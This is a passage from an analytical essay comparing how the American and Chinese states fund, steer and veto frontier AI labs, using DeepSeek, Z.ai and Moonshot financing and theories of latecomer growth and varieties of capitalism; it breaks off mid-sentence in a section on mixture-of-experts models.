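In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. Police forces hire these companies to analyse video from street cameras, which gives the companies access to far more images of faces than they could collect themselves. The economists asked whether this access helped the companies make products for private customers, such as software that tracks shoppers. The police work could equally have hindered those products by tying up engineers.

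They identified 7,837 companies and linked them to almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Registration records showed when each company released new software, and a neural network sorted the products by intended customer. The economists called a police contract data-rich if the area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median area, and data-scarce if it had fewer. They then estimated

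*y*(*i*,*t*) = Σ β₁ × *T* × *Data*(*i*) + Σ β₂ × *T* + α(*t*) + γ(*i*) + ε(*i*,*t*)

*y* is the number of commercial products that company *i* had released by half-year *t*. *T* marks each half-year before or after the company's first police contract, and β₁ and β₂ take separate values for each. *Data* is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 otherwise. α removes effects shared by all companies at a given time, γ removes permanent differences between companies, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The important number is β₁, the extra output that follows a data-rich contract compared with a data-scarce one. Because both groups won police contracts, the benefits of any such contract, such as cash or prestige, should largely cancel out.

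Three years after the contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released 1.9 more commercial products than expected from the comparison, an increase of 20.2% over their level before the contract. The standard error is 0.55, which gives a plausible range of about 0.8 to 2.9. They had also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%. These companies were already older and better funded, which could have explained the result. But their output had not been growing faster before the contracts, and controlling for age, funding and earlier output barely changed the estimate.

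This is good evidence that Chinese government data helped one branch of AI, but weaker evidence about frontier models, which learn mainly from text and code rather than police video. *AI-tocracy*, a companion study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial-recognition AI. This suggests that officials wanted surveillance and that commercial innovation was to some extent a by-product.

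The venture-fund study covers state money more directly. Beraja, Peng and colleagues traced the holdings of 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of intermediaries to find which companies received the money. At the time of investment, privately backed AI companies had produced three times as much software as government-backed ones. But by the end of 2023, the government-backed companies had increased their output by around 500%, growing slightly faster than the privately backed ones.

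That comparison overstates the case for the state, because percentage growth is easier from a low base. A company that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, while one that goes from three to fifteen grows by only 400% but adds more than twice as many products. The privately backed companies did end up with more software in total. The study also has no equivalent of the data-scarce police contracts, so the government funds may have picked companies that would have grown anyway.

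Of the 4,115 companies in its data that both government and private funds had backed, about 71% received government money first. Private funds were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the fund's money had arrived through an intermediary. This suggests that private investors respond more to official approval than to the money, particularly when a company has little else to show. Such approval is useful information in a country where policy can make or ruin an industry. The economists say that more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the cost.

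The best-known assessment of the industry as a whole is RAND's *Full Stack*, in which Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined Chinese policy at every level from chips to applications. They expect it to speed up the country's progress through support for research, talent, subsidised computing and applications. But they attribute most of the growth so far to innovation at private technology companies and criticise some of the support as wasteful, including how chips are shared out among companies. They predict that China will remain at least a close second to the United States because it has both market competition and state investment.

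RAND's conclusion doesn't support the strongest version of the two-foundations view. The Chinese state has paid for much of what surrounds the labs, including chip factories, power stations and data centres, and has supplied a large share of venture capital, but there is little evidence that it produced DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models.

### Strengths and weaknesses of each system

People who hold the view disagree about which foundation is better. Admirers of the American system point out that it can finance uncertain projects quickly and on a large scale. CSIS notes that investors will value a company like OpenAI very highly while its revenue is still small, which lets it pay for data centres years before revenue from customers could cover them. Investors can also back several competing labs at once, without the government having to decide which approach to AI is right.

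Investors' willingness to pay in advance is also the system's main weakness, because they can withdraw if they are disappointed. CSIS calculates that without data-centre equipment and software, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, so the wider economy also depends on their continued investment. Even with enough money, companies can't always get what they need on time. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, and American AI companies increasingly warn that they will run short of electricity.

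Supporters of the Chinese approach answer that it provides those slow, physical things, and they point to its record in other industries. *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), from the USCC, a US congressional commission critical of Beijing, found that industrial policy on an unprecedented scale had helped China lead global innovation in many of the sectors it targeted. An essay in American Affairs argues that Beijing may be right about where AI's benefits will appear over the medium and long term, and that Americans are wrong to assume it has settled for second best.

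Electric vehicles are the favourite precedent. Wang describes how subsidies, tax breaks and easy licences led to the creation of about 500 electric-vehicle ventures between 2015 and 2019. Roughly 400 closed once subsidies began to shrink, but the survivors had learned to make cars so cheaply that BYD sold about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla in 2025. Something similar has happened in AI. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many nearly identical, and the price war that followed cut the price of using them by more than 90%. Investors lost money, but customers got cheap models and the remaining labs had to become efficient.

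The precedent has limits. A carmaker improves by making millions of cars, and China could make the batteries and motors itself. A frontier lab needs a very large number of advanced chips for one training run, and spreading chips among 130 developers makes it harder for any of them to get enough. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the rush of similar models a significant waste of computing power. Exporting the surplus also has political consequences. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) points out that foreign governments respond to a flood of Chinese manufactured goods with tariffs and subsidies of their own.

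The approach also makes it harder for companies to finance themselves. Competition for state support, about 80% of which comes from local governments, draws more companies into a sector than can make a profit there. CSIS reports that total profits in electric vehicles fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024. Support can also end abruptly. About a third of supported industries receive it for only one year, which makes investors cautious and raises the cost of capital. Local governments also have less to offer now. According to Beraja, Peng and colleagues, local governments created an average of 238 guidance funds a year from 2013 to 2018. From 2019, the average for government funds in general was only 115 a year, as the economy slowed and the rules tightened.

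Low valuations are the result that matters most to a company that wants to build data centres. At the start of 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla alone. A highly valued company can raise tens of billions of dollars by selling a small stake, whereas a Chinese rival would have to sell a much larger one.

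## The view that the two systems are less different than they look

The best-known Chinese labs found it much easier to raise money in 2026. Z.ai raised HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) in July by issuing new shares equal to about 4% of its Hong Kong stock, according to the financial site 金融界's *刚刚，智谱股价跌近28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿* (2026). DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in October by selling about 17% of the company. American labs finance themselves in much the same way.

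People who think the contrast between market and state is overdrawn start from deals like these. They see China's leading labs as private companies that depend on investors and customers. They also point out that the American government has become a shareholder in the chip industry and now influences when new models come out and who may use them. Both points are largely true, but they reduce the contrast less than they seem to.

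### How the Chinese labs raise money

DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and for years its founder, Liang Wenfeng, refused outside money. When he accepted some in June 2026, he got much better terms than most Chinese founders do. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that nearly all investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and can't sell for five years. Most Chinese deals include buy-back clauses that favor the investor.

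Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019. On 8 January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, with a market value of $7 billion. CAISI notes that this value had risen to $65 billion by mid-July. That was about 620 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan (about $105 million), which was more than double the previous year's. Z.ai lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025. Investors in Hong Kong, like those in America, are therefore willing to value an AI developer at far more than its revenue, though their willingness has limits. Yicai Global's *Z.AI's Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* (2026) reports that the shares fell by as much as 10.5% on the day in September when Z.ai announced a plan to raise about $5 billion more from new shares and convertible bonds.

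Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 after studying AI at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and HSG, the former Chinese arm of the American investor Sequoia. According to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), Moonshot has applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, and the banks involved include Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank. Moonshot was also negotiating for Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host Kimi in return for a share of the revenue. The listing may take place in the first quarter of 2027, according to Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026).

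| Developer | Origins | Recent financing | Latest reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Side project at a hedge fund | Two private rounds in 2026, about $23 billion in all | $92 billion (November) |
| Z.ai | Tsinghua University researchers | Hong Kong listing in January, $4 billion share sale in July | $66 billion (September) |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up founded in 2023 | Over $2 billion in May, Hong Kong listing in preparation | $50 billion (October) |
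| MiniMax | Start-up | Hong Kong listing | $18 billion (June) |

The values of the two listed companies go out of date quickly. On 27 November alone, Z.ai's shares were up almost 20% and MiniMax's 18%, according to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026).

DeepSeek's two rounds raised nearly twice the $12.4 billion that Stanford counted for all private AI investment in China in 2025, although some of the money came from state investors and from Liang himself. The 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide to how Chinese labs finance themselves now, but they may still be a reasonable guide to the size of the American lead, because American labs also raised more in 2026. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February, as Grogan notes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

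### Competition among Chinese labs

These four companies compete with many others. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, while the American frontier is mainly a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese entrants include Meituan, a food-delivery company that released LongCat 2.0 in June. By the end of that month, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter.

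Share prices give an idea of how directly the labs threaten one another. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Z.ai's shares fell by 28%. The announcement was not the only cause, since the whole Hong Kong market was falling and some of Z.ai's early investors had just become free to sell. Investors who had paid HK$1,588 for Z.ai's new shares had lost 30% within a week. *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reports that shares in Z.ai and MiniMax both fell sharply again in October, when Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro.

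MiniMax released M4, an open-weight model with 2.74 trillion parameters, on 3 December. The company charges foreign customers $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens. Its shares rose more than 40% the next day, according to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026).

Chinese industrial policy tends to produce crowded markets, as it did with electric cars, so this competition is weaker evidence against state control than it first appears. Stronger evidence is that officials show little sign of choosing the winners. No plan singled out a hedge fund's side project or a food-delivery company to build leading models, and shareholders bear the losses when a rival releases something better.

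### State investors

Government money has nevertheless become more common in Chinese AI companies. The data company PitchBook counted fewer than 10 AI deals a year involving government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

DeepSeek's first funding round was less state-led than it looked in May, when press reports named the state's chip fund as the lead investor. South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* reports that Liang, DeepSeek's founder, was the largest backer, supplying around 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan. The round valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan, so the outside investors together received roughly 7.5% of the company. China's state-backed AI investment fund did get special treatment, buying its stake directly instead of through Liang's partnership and keeping its voting rights.

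DeepSeek raised more state money in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes some of the investors as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists the investors from company registration records. Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL each supplied about 9.6% of the money. The state-owned phone company China Mobile and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7%. China Telecom, which is state-owned, also contributed.

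These percentages refer to the round, not to DeepSeek as a whole. The investors in the round hold 17.3% of DeepSeek between them, so China Mobile's share of the company is

0.077 × 0.173 = 0.013, or 1.3%

Adding both rounds together, outside investors hold a little under a quarter of DeepSeek. Liang is still firmly in charge.

China Mobile also took part in Moonshot's May round, and Reuters reported in March 2025 that Z.ai had accepted money from investment companies owned by Hangzhou and other cities. At least three of the four labs have some state money, but it seems to have come as minority investments in companies the state didn't start. The AI fund invested in DeepSeek 17 months after the release of R1, so its money can't explain how DeepSeek became famous.

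### Washington as shareholder and gatekeeper

The American government has meanwhile become more involved in its own AI industry. In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel announced that the government would buy 9.9% of its shares for $8.9 billion, using grants and awards it had already promised the company. The government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. That December the Commerce Department agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up that develops lasers for chipmaking, in return for shares. The Intel stake cost more than the $8.2 billion in China's national AI fund.

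Washington's dealings with the labs have been more confrontational. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the government designated the company a supply chain risk in February 2026, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March. Grogan interprets the episode as the government reasserting its historic role as gatekeeper of strategic technology.

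In June President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. The order provides for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine top models up to 30 days before release. It does not require a licence, and Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have required one without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress.

The companies had little choice about the government's actions that month. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5. In practice the whole public lost access, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

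Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. OpenAI complied but objected to this becoming "the long-term default." RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

The administration reportedly settled the details of the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them. On 29 September it reached the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

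Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats all this as licensing in practice. That conclusion has support on both sides of American politics. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, reaches it in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and FAI, a think tank on the right, makes a similar argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

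Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration acted against Anthropic to pursue its feud with the company and was not seriously alarmed by the model. If so, the June withdrawal reflects one company's conflict with the administration more than American institutions. But the limits on GPT-5.6 followed within two weeks, and OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration, so a feud can't be the only explanation.

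### Control without ownership

People who see two different foundations can reply that shareholdings are a poor guide to the state's power over Chinese companies. Reuters reported in August 2021 that a state-owned investor had bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary that year and appointed one of its directors. China Mobile's 1.3% stake in DeepSeek could likewise matter more than its size suggests, although there is no public evidence that it comes with similar rights. Chinese law also requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organizations, whether or not the state owns any shares.

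Chinese regulators can override decisions that an American company would regard as its own. Moonshot once had an overseas holding company, a common arrangement that makes foreign investment easier. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* links the dismantling of that structure to action by Chinese regulators, and China Money Network reports that Moonshot had to move its legal home to China before it could apply to list. A stock-market listing therefore gave the government an opportunity to tighten its hold on the company, even though people cite listings as a sign of market discipline.

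The reply about the American side is that stopping a model is very different from planning an industry. Neither the June order nor the accord gives any lab a research programme or leads cities to set up investment funds. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of company-by-company interventions without clear rules, which is nearly the opposite of a five-year plan.

This is convincing for models but not for chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for making semiconductors in the United States, not far below the $47.5 billion in the latest of China's three national chip funds. The Intel stake grew partly out of that programme. Both governments have an industrial policy for semiconductors and own shares in chip companies.

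### Who funds, who directs and who can veto

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the state's role as a single thing. Funding AI, choosing what companies build, and blocking products are separate powers, and a government can use one without the others. The table compares the two countries on each of these powers as it applies to frontier models.

| Power | United States | China | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
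| Funding the labs | Private investors, stock markets and large technology companies | Mostly the same, plus state investors with small stakes | Drawing closer |
| Directing their work | The companies themselves | The companies, under national plans that favour certain uses and suppliers | Different, with no clear trend |
| Vetoing a release | The federal government, mostly through informal pressure | Regulators, under formal rules | Drawing closer |

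American and Chinese frontier labs are becoming more alike in how they raise money, though not in how much they raise. A year earlier, none of the four Chinese labs had shares on a stock exchange, and DeepSeek had no outside investors. The rest of Chinese AI has been moving the other way. Deals with government-linked investors kept rising through 2025, and state capital supplied most of the new money for Chinese venture funds in 2024. Whether funding appears to be converging therefore depends on whether one looks at frontier labs or at start-ups in general. The labs are the better guide for comparing frontier models, although they also need chips and electricity from the wider economy.

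**Direction.** The two-foundations view is strongest here. Beijing publishes goals for where AI should spread and which Chinese suppliers should benefit, and companies have reasons to follow them. MiniMax, for example, prepared M4 to run on chips from Huawei and Alibaba, although it didn't train the model on Chinese chips. Beijing wants companies to do this, but one that struggled to buy American chips would probably have done it anyway, so it's hard to say how much difference Beijing's plans made.

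The nearest American equivalent is the Pentagon's attempt to set the terms on which it could use Claude, but that dispute was over how one customer could use a finished product. The two countries already differed in how they directed work on models before 2025, and nothing since has clearly widened or narrowed that difference.

American policy has changed most on the government's power to veto AI products. The Trump administration came into office promising not to interfere with the industry and rescinded the previous administration's requirements. By the summer of 2026 it had taken one company's best models off the market and limited the launch of another's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that the Chinese government already has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may say. It warns that vetting models before release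 could give the White House similar leverage, because labs couldn't earn revenue from a new model until the government had vetted it.

The American veto is still much narrower. The US government justified its interventions on security grounds, whereas Chinese rules also cover political speech. Anthropic's models were available again within three weeks. An American company can also sue the government, as Anthropic had already done over the supply chain designation, while a Chinese lab has no realistic equivalent.

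In one respect, though, the American system is harder for companies to deal with. China has had published rules since 2023 on what companies must do before offering a chatbot to the public, while the US administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its own framework. Nearly all the change on vetoes has come from the United States. That change rests on executive action and informal pressure, so a court or a new president could undo much of it quickly.

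## What theories of institutions and innovation predict

Forecasting from institutional differences requires a theory of how institutions affect technology. Economists and political scientists have produced several, mostly to explain factories, cars and the growth of whole economies. These changed more slowly than AI, where a rival may match a new product within months, but the theories' predictions are still specific enough to check.

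### Gerschenkron's latecomers

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the Harvard economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) studied how continental Europe industrialised after Britain. He broadly accepted Marx's claim that less developed countries would come to resemble industrial ones, since Germany had followed England some decades later. But he thought latecomers industrialised differently because they lacked things Britain had started with, such as private investors rich enough to pay for factories. In Germany, big banks supplied the long-term capital instead. Russia's banks were too weak for that, so the state took on that role. Fishlow (2003) identifies this substitution for missing prerequisites as the book's central idea. Latecomers could also grow faster than the leader had, because they could adopt machinery that others had already invented.

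Recent work supports the Russian part of the argument. In *Financing Late Industrialisation*, Suesse and Grigoriadis (2025) measured how far individual factories in the Russian Empire were from State Bank branches. Better access to the bank led to faster growth in a factory's revenue, mechanisation and output per worker. The effect was larger in regions with few commercial banks and small markets, as one would expect if public credit was making up for a lack of private credit.

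Applied to AI, the theory predicts that China would use state money where America uses its deep capital markets, and that the labs with the most state support would do most of the catching up. The first prediction is roughly right, since state funds grew to dominate Chinese venture capital as foreign investors left.

The second does much worse. In Epoch AI's data, Chinese models had matched ten American records by September 2026. Moonshot was the first Chinese lab to do so in four cases, Alibaba in three, Z.ai in two and DeepSeek in one. Only Z.ai's two matches and the two by Moonshot's Kimi K3 came from labs with publicly reported state investors at the time of release, and China Mobile had invested in Moonshot only two months before K3 came out. DeepSeek was still funded by its founder's hedge fund when it released R1. The labs that narrowed the gap were therefore not the most state-directed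 organisations in Chinese AI. State-financed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory were not the first to match any record, though some of them aim at basic research rather than record scores.

A defender of Gerschenkron could reply that the state should matter only where private money is missing, as the evidence from Russian factories also suggests. That description fits Chinese chipmaking much better than it fits the labs. Beijing's three national funds have spent or promised 687 billion yuan on chipmaking. On this reading, his theory applies to the labs' suppliers, and its prediction depends on whether Chinese chips become good enough to train frontier models.

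### The distance-to-frontier model

Gerschenkron's theory explains how a latecomer starts to catch up, but not what happens when it has nearly caught up. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) argues that institutions that help a country catch up can later keep it from reaching the frontier.

In their model, companies improve their technology by copying the world's best or by innovating. Copying takes money and experience but no exceptional skill. Innovation depends much more on having the right people in charge, so an innovating economy has to replace unsuccessful managers and make room for new companies. An economy can't fully do both. If it shelters established companies, they keep their profits and can invest more, but the weak ones survive along with the strong. The economists call this an investment-based strategy. An innovation-based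 strategy gives up some investment to get better managers and companies.

The better strategy depends on how far the country is behind the frontier. A country that is far behind has a lot to copy, so investment matters most. As it nears the frontier, it has little left to copy and its growth has to come from innovation.

A stripped-down version shows how a country can get stuck. Let *a* be the country's technology as a fraction of the frontier's, and let the frontier grow by a fraction *g* each year. If *c* is the yearly gain from copying and *n* measures how well the country builds on its own technology, then

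*a*(next year) = (*c* + *n* × *a*) / (1 + *g*)

Suppose the frontier grows by 10% a year. The investment-based strategy has *c* = 0.20 and *n* = 0.85, and the innovation-based one has *c* = 0.10 and *n* = 1.00. (These numbers are invented.)

- A country at 50% of the frontier reaches 57% the next year with the investment-based strategy and 55% with the other.
- At 67% the two strategies do equally well, so this is the point at which to switch.
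- At 80% the investment-based strategy stops closing the gap altogether. The innovation-based one would take the country to 82% and eventually to the frontier.

A country that never switches stays at 80% of the leader's level. It grows by 10% a year, as the leader does, but remains about two years and four months behind permanently. The trap is therefore a constant lag, which is the weakest meaning of "convergence".

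Companies left to themselves may switch at the wrong time. In the earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2002) explain that the switch can come too soon because investors don't receive the full benefit of their investments, which gives a government some reason to subsidise investment. It can also come too late, because established companies have accumulated profits that protect them from better newcomers. Subsidies make the second problem worse by enriching companies, which then have the motive and the means to lobby to keep the subsidies. In South Korea, courts convicted the heads of Samsung, Daewoo and Jinro of bribing two former presidents.

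The paper's best examples of the trap are in Latin America. Mexico's output per worker rose from 33% of the American level in 1950 to 63% in 1981 behind high trade barriers, then slipped back. Brazil and Peru stalled at about 35%. Hong Kong and Singapore, which had more competitive policies, started lower and reached 70% or more by 2000. The Korean case fits less well, because Samsung later became one of the world's leading makers of memory chips. The economists find it plausible that selecting good managers matters more for innovation than for copying, but they concede that they have no direct evidence for this crucial assumption.

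One of them, Zilibotti, applies the model to China in *Growing and Slowing Down Like China*. He credits the reforms of the 1980s and 1990s with extraordinary growth through investment and foreign technology. He argues that the 2008 stimulus appears to have kept investment-led growth going past the point where it was best for the country.

### How well the model fits Chinese AI

For AI, the model predicts a Chinese industry that quickly narrows the gap and then stays just behind. The record seems to fit this prediction. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 for fourteen months, but the lags since late 2024 have averaged six and a half months, with no clear trend.

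The model's reasons fit China much less well. In the model, the follower is stuck because it shelters old companies from competition. But Moonshot was founded in 2023, and a rival's new AI model can cut a Chinese lab's share price by a quarter in a day. Parts of the American industry fit the description better. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are large, established companies that invest enormous retained profits, and the younger OpenAI and Anthropic depend on them for computing power. Applied literally, the model gives at least as much reason to worry about American incumbents as about Chinese ones.

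The model also predicts that economies invest less as they approach the frontier. American AI companies are at the frontier and are investing more than ever, because a new idea about training often has to be tested on tens of thousands of chips to see whether it works. If innovation itself requires huge investment, the model's central trade-off is much weaker in AI than in the industries the model was meant to describe.

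A constant lag doesn't require a trap anyway. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, present a model in which every follower ends up growing as fast as the frontier. If it falls further behind, there is more to copy and progress gets easier. If it gets closer, progress gets harder. Its institutions affect only how far behind it settles. The follower's long-run technology, as a fraction *q* of the frontier's, is

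*q* = (θ × β × π / (Γ × (ρ + *g*)))^(1/ε)

Here θ is the country's ability to absorb foreign technology, β is the chance that a company keeps its profits instead of losing them to corruption or seizure, and π is the profit from each new technology. Γ is the cost of adopting one, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the frontier's growth rate, and ε measures how much easier progress becomes the further behind a country is.

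With the values the economists use for their main diagram, the follower is at 55% of the frontier, which is a lag of 40 years if the frontier grows at 1.5% a year. If the frontier's growth doubles to 3% and nothing else changes, the follower drops to 36% of the frontier, but its lag shortens to 34 years. Something similar seems to have happened in AI after September 2024, when American progress sped up and the gap grew in points but not in months. A wider gap in ability is therefore not evidence that Chinese institutions have got worse.

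### Varieties of capitalism

Both of these models rank institutions by how close to the frontier they bring a country. Hall and Soskice argue instead, in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), that different institutions suit different kinds of innovation, so two rich countries can specialise without either being ahead.

Peter Hall and David Soskice distinguish two types of economy. In a liberal market economy, such as the United States, companies deal with workers, investors and suppliers mainly through competition and formal contracts. In a coordinated market economy, such as Germany, they rely more on lasting relationships with banks that know them well, employees who stay for decades and rivals that help set training standards.

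Liberal economies should be better at radical innovation, which means entirely new products or major changes in how a company makes things. Companies there can quickly hire the experts they need and dismiss them if a project fails. Venture capital lets scientists take their own ideas to market, and powerful chief executives can change a company's direction without much consultation. Coordinated economies should be better at incremental innovation, which means steady small improvements to existing products, because skilled workers with secure jobs will suggest changes that might otherwise threaten their jobs.

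Hall and Soskice checked this against European patents in thirty fields of technology, for 1983–84 and 1993–94. For each field, they subtracted its share of the world's patents from its share of a country's. If machine tools made up 6% of German patents and 4% of the world's, for instance, Germany would score plus two points. The German and American results were almost opposite. Germans specialised in machine tools, transport and mechanical engineering, and Americans in biotechnology, semiconductors and telecommunications.

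This test has two weaknesses. It classifies whole fields as radical or incremental, so a trivial improvement to a chip counts as radical and a revolutionary machine tool counts as incremental. It also compares only two countries. *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation* (Taylor, 2004) tested the theory's predictions across the industrialised democracies and found that the data didn't support them. The evidence in the theory's favour depended heavily on including the United States among the liberal economies. America may be unusually inventive because of its size, its universities or its military research, none of which follows from having a liberal market economy. Hall (2015) acknowledges that the framework is contested but maintains that institutional advantages explain why globalisation hasn't made rich economies alike.

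Taylor's objection is particularly damaging here, since any comparison of American and Chinese AI includes the United States, the exceptional country. Britain is a useful check because its market institutions are much like America's. It also has excellent AI researchers, but its most famous lab, DeepMind, belongs to Google.

China doesn't match either type. It has venture capital, stock-market listings and fierce competition, as a liberal economy would. Liang Wenfeng's control of DeepSeek also fits the liberal type, in which Hall and Soskice expect power to be concentrated at the top of a company. But the Chinese state also steers investment and can override a company's decisions. Hall and Soskice accept that not every economy fits their scheme and discuss France, where many managers come from a few elite schools and the civil service and tend to look to the state for help. France resembles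 China more than Germany does, but not closely. *Can Innovation Be Induced by State Involvement in the Market?* adds state capitalism to the framework for such cases.

If one nevertheless treats China as the more coordinated of the two, American labs should introduce new kinds of AI system while Chinese labs make them cheaper and better. DeepSeek's R1, a cheaper answer to OpenAI's first reasoning models, offers some support for this. But followers in any economic system spend much of their time improving on the leader's work, so the pattern could reflect China's position as a follower rather than its institutions. People also disagree about what counts as radical innovation. If a model does the same work for a tenth of the price, an engineer might consider it an incremental improvement, while a business that could never afford the original might consider it a new product.

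(Jeffrey Ding's theory of technology diffusion, in which countries gain most from spreading a general-purpose technology widely, concerns the use of AI more than the quality of the models.)

### Inference from two countries

Even a theory that fitted the record perfectly would have little evidence behind it. The United States and China differ not only in their institutions but also in size, language, supply of experienced researchers, how much customers can pay, and access to advanced chips. A comparison of two countries cannot alone show which of these differences explains the American lead.

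Bad institutions lower β, the chance of keeping one's profits, while export controls raise Γ, the cost of adopting frontier technology. The formula for the follower's position contains β divided by Γ, so a 20% fall in β produces the same gap as a 25% rise in Γ. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the gap alone which of them caused it.

Waiting for more data has limited value because institutions change slowly and successive models aren't independent tests. The ten completed lags in Epoch AI's data come from six Chinese models, each of which drew on earlier ones. The two countries aren't independent of each other either. Moonshot's founder studied in Pittsburgh, so American universities contributed to the Chinese side of the comparison.

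Comparing labs within one country is more informative, because they share a language, a government and roughly the same restrictions on chips. The ownership of the leading Chinese labs is therefore some evidence against the strong version of Gerschenkron's prediction. Sudden changes can also help if only one thing changes at a time, but in 2026 Chinese labs gained access to far more private capital, and the US government began to hold back American models and tightened its chip rules.

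### Four predictions

China could also overtake the United States. Copying can't produce this, since a country that has caught up has nobody left to copy. But some economists have modelled how a laggard can jump ahead when a new technology makes the leader's experience less valuable. In AI, that technology might be a training method that needs far fewer chips and leaves American companies with data centres they no longer need.

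The other possibility is that institutions have no lasting effect on model quality. Ideas might spread too quickly for any national advantage to survive, or the lag might depend on the supply of chips and researchers, regardless of who owns the labs. This is hard to test because a country's institutions also influence how many chips it can make and how many researchers stay.

All four predictions need at least two or three more years of releases, measured on tests that the best models haven't exhausted.

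| Prediction | Main theory behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting lag: Chinese models stay several months behind | Distance to the frontier | Chinese labs match several American records in a row within a month or two, or the lag grows steadily past a year |
| Overtaking: Chinese models take a durable lead | Leapfrogging | Labs adopt a major new training method and the lag stays the same |
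| Different kinds of innovation: American labs originate, Chinese labs refine | Varieties of capitalism | Chinese labs introduce as many widely copied new methods as American labs do |
| No lasting effect: the lag depends on other things | None; institutions don't matter for model quality | A clear lag remains after labs in both countries have similar chips, staff and budgets |

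## How Chinese labs kept pace

There is good evidence that Chinese labs kept pace both by training on the answers of American models and through their own engineering. The dispute is about how much each contributed. If they relied mainly on copying, they will stay behind, because copying can't take a follower past the leader, and they will fall further behind if American companies manage to stop them. Stopping the copying would change little if they kept pace mainly through their own engineering.

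The engineering is easier to examine because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish papers on how they build their models. Anyone can also download the weights and check that the design matches the papers.

### Large models that use few of their parameters

In a conventional language model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into separate blocks called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. Google researchers popularised the design in 2017. The Chinese labs' main contribution was to make it work with very many small experts.

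| Model | Total parameters | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (December 2024 and January 2025) | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 16 of 896 experts |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup memory | 8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing |

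DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. A common rule of thumb allows six calculations for each active parameter and each token of training text, which gives

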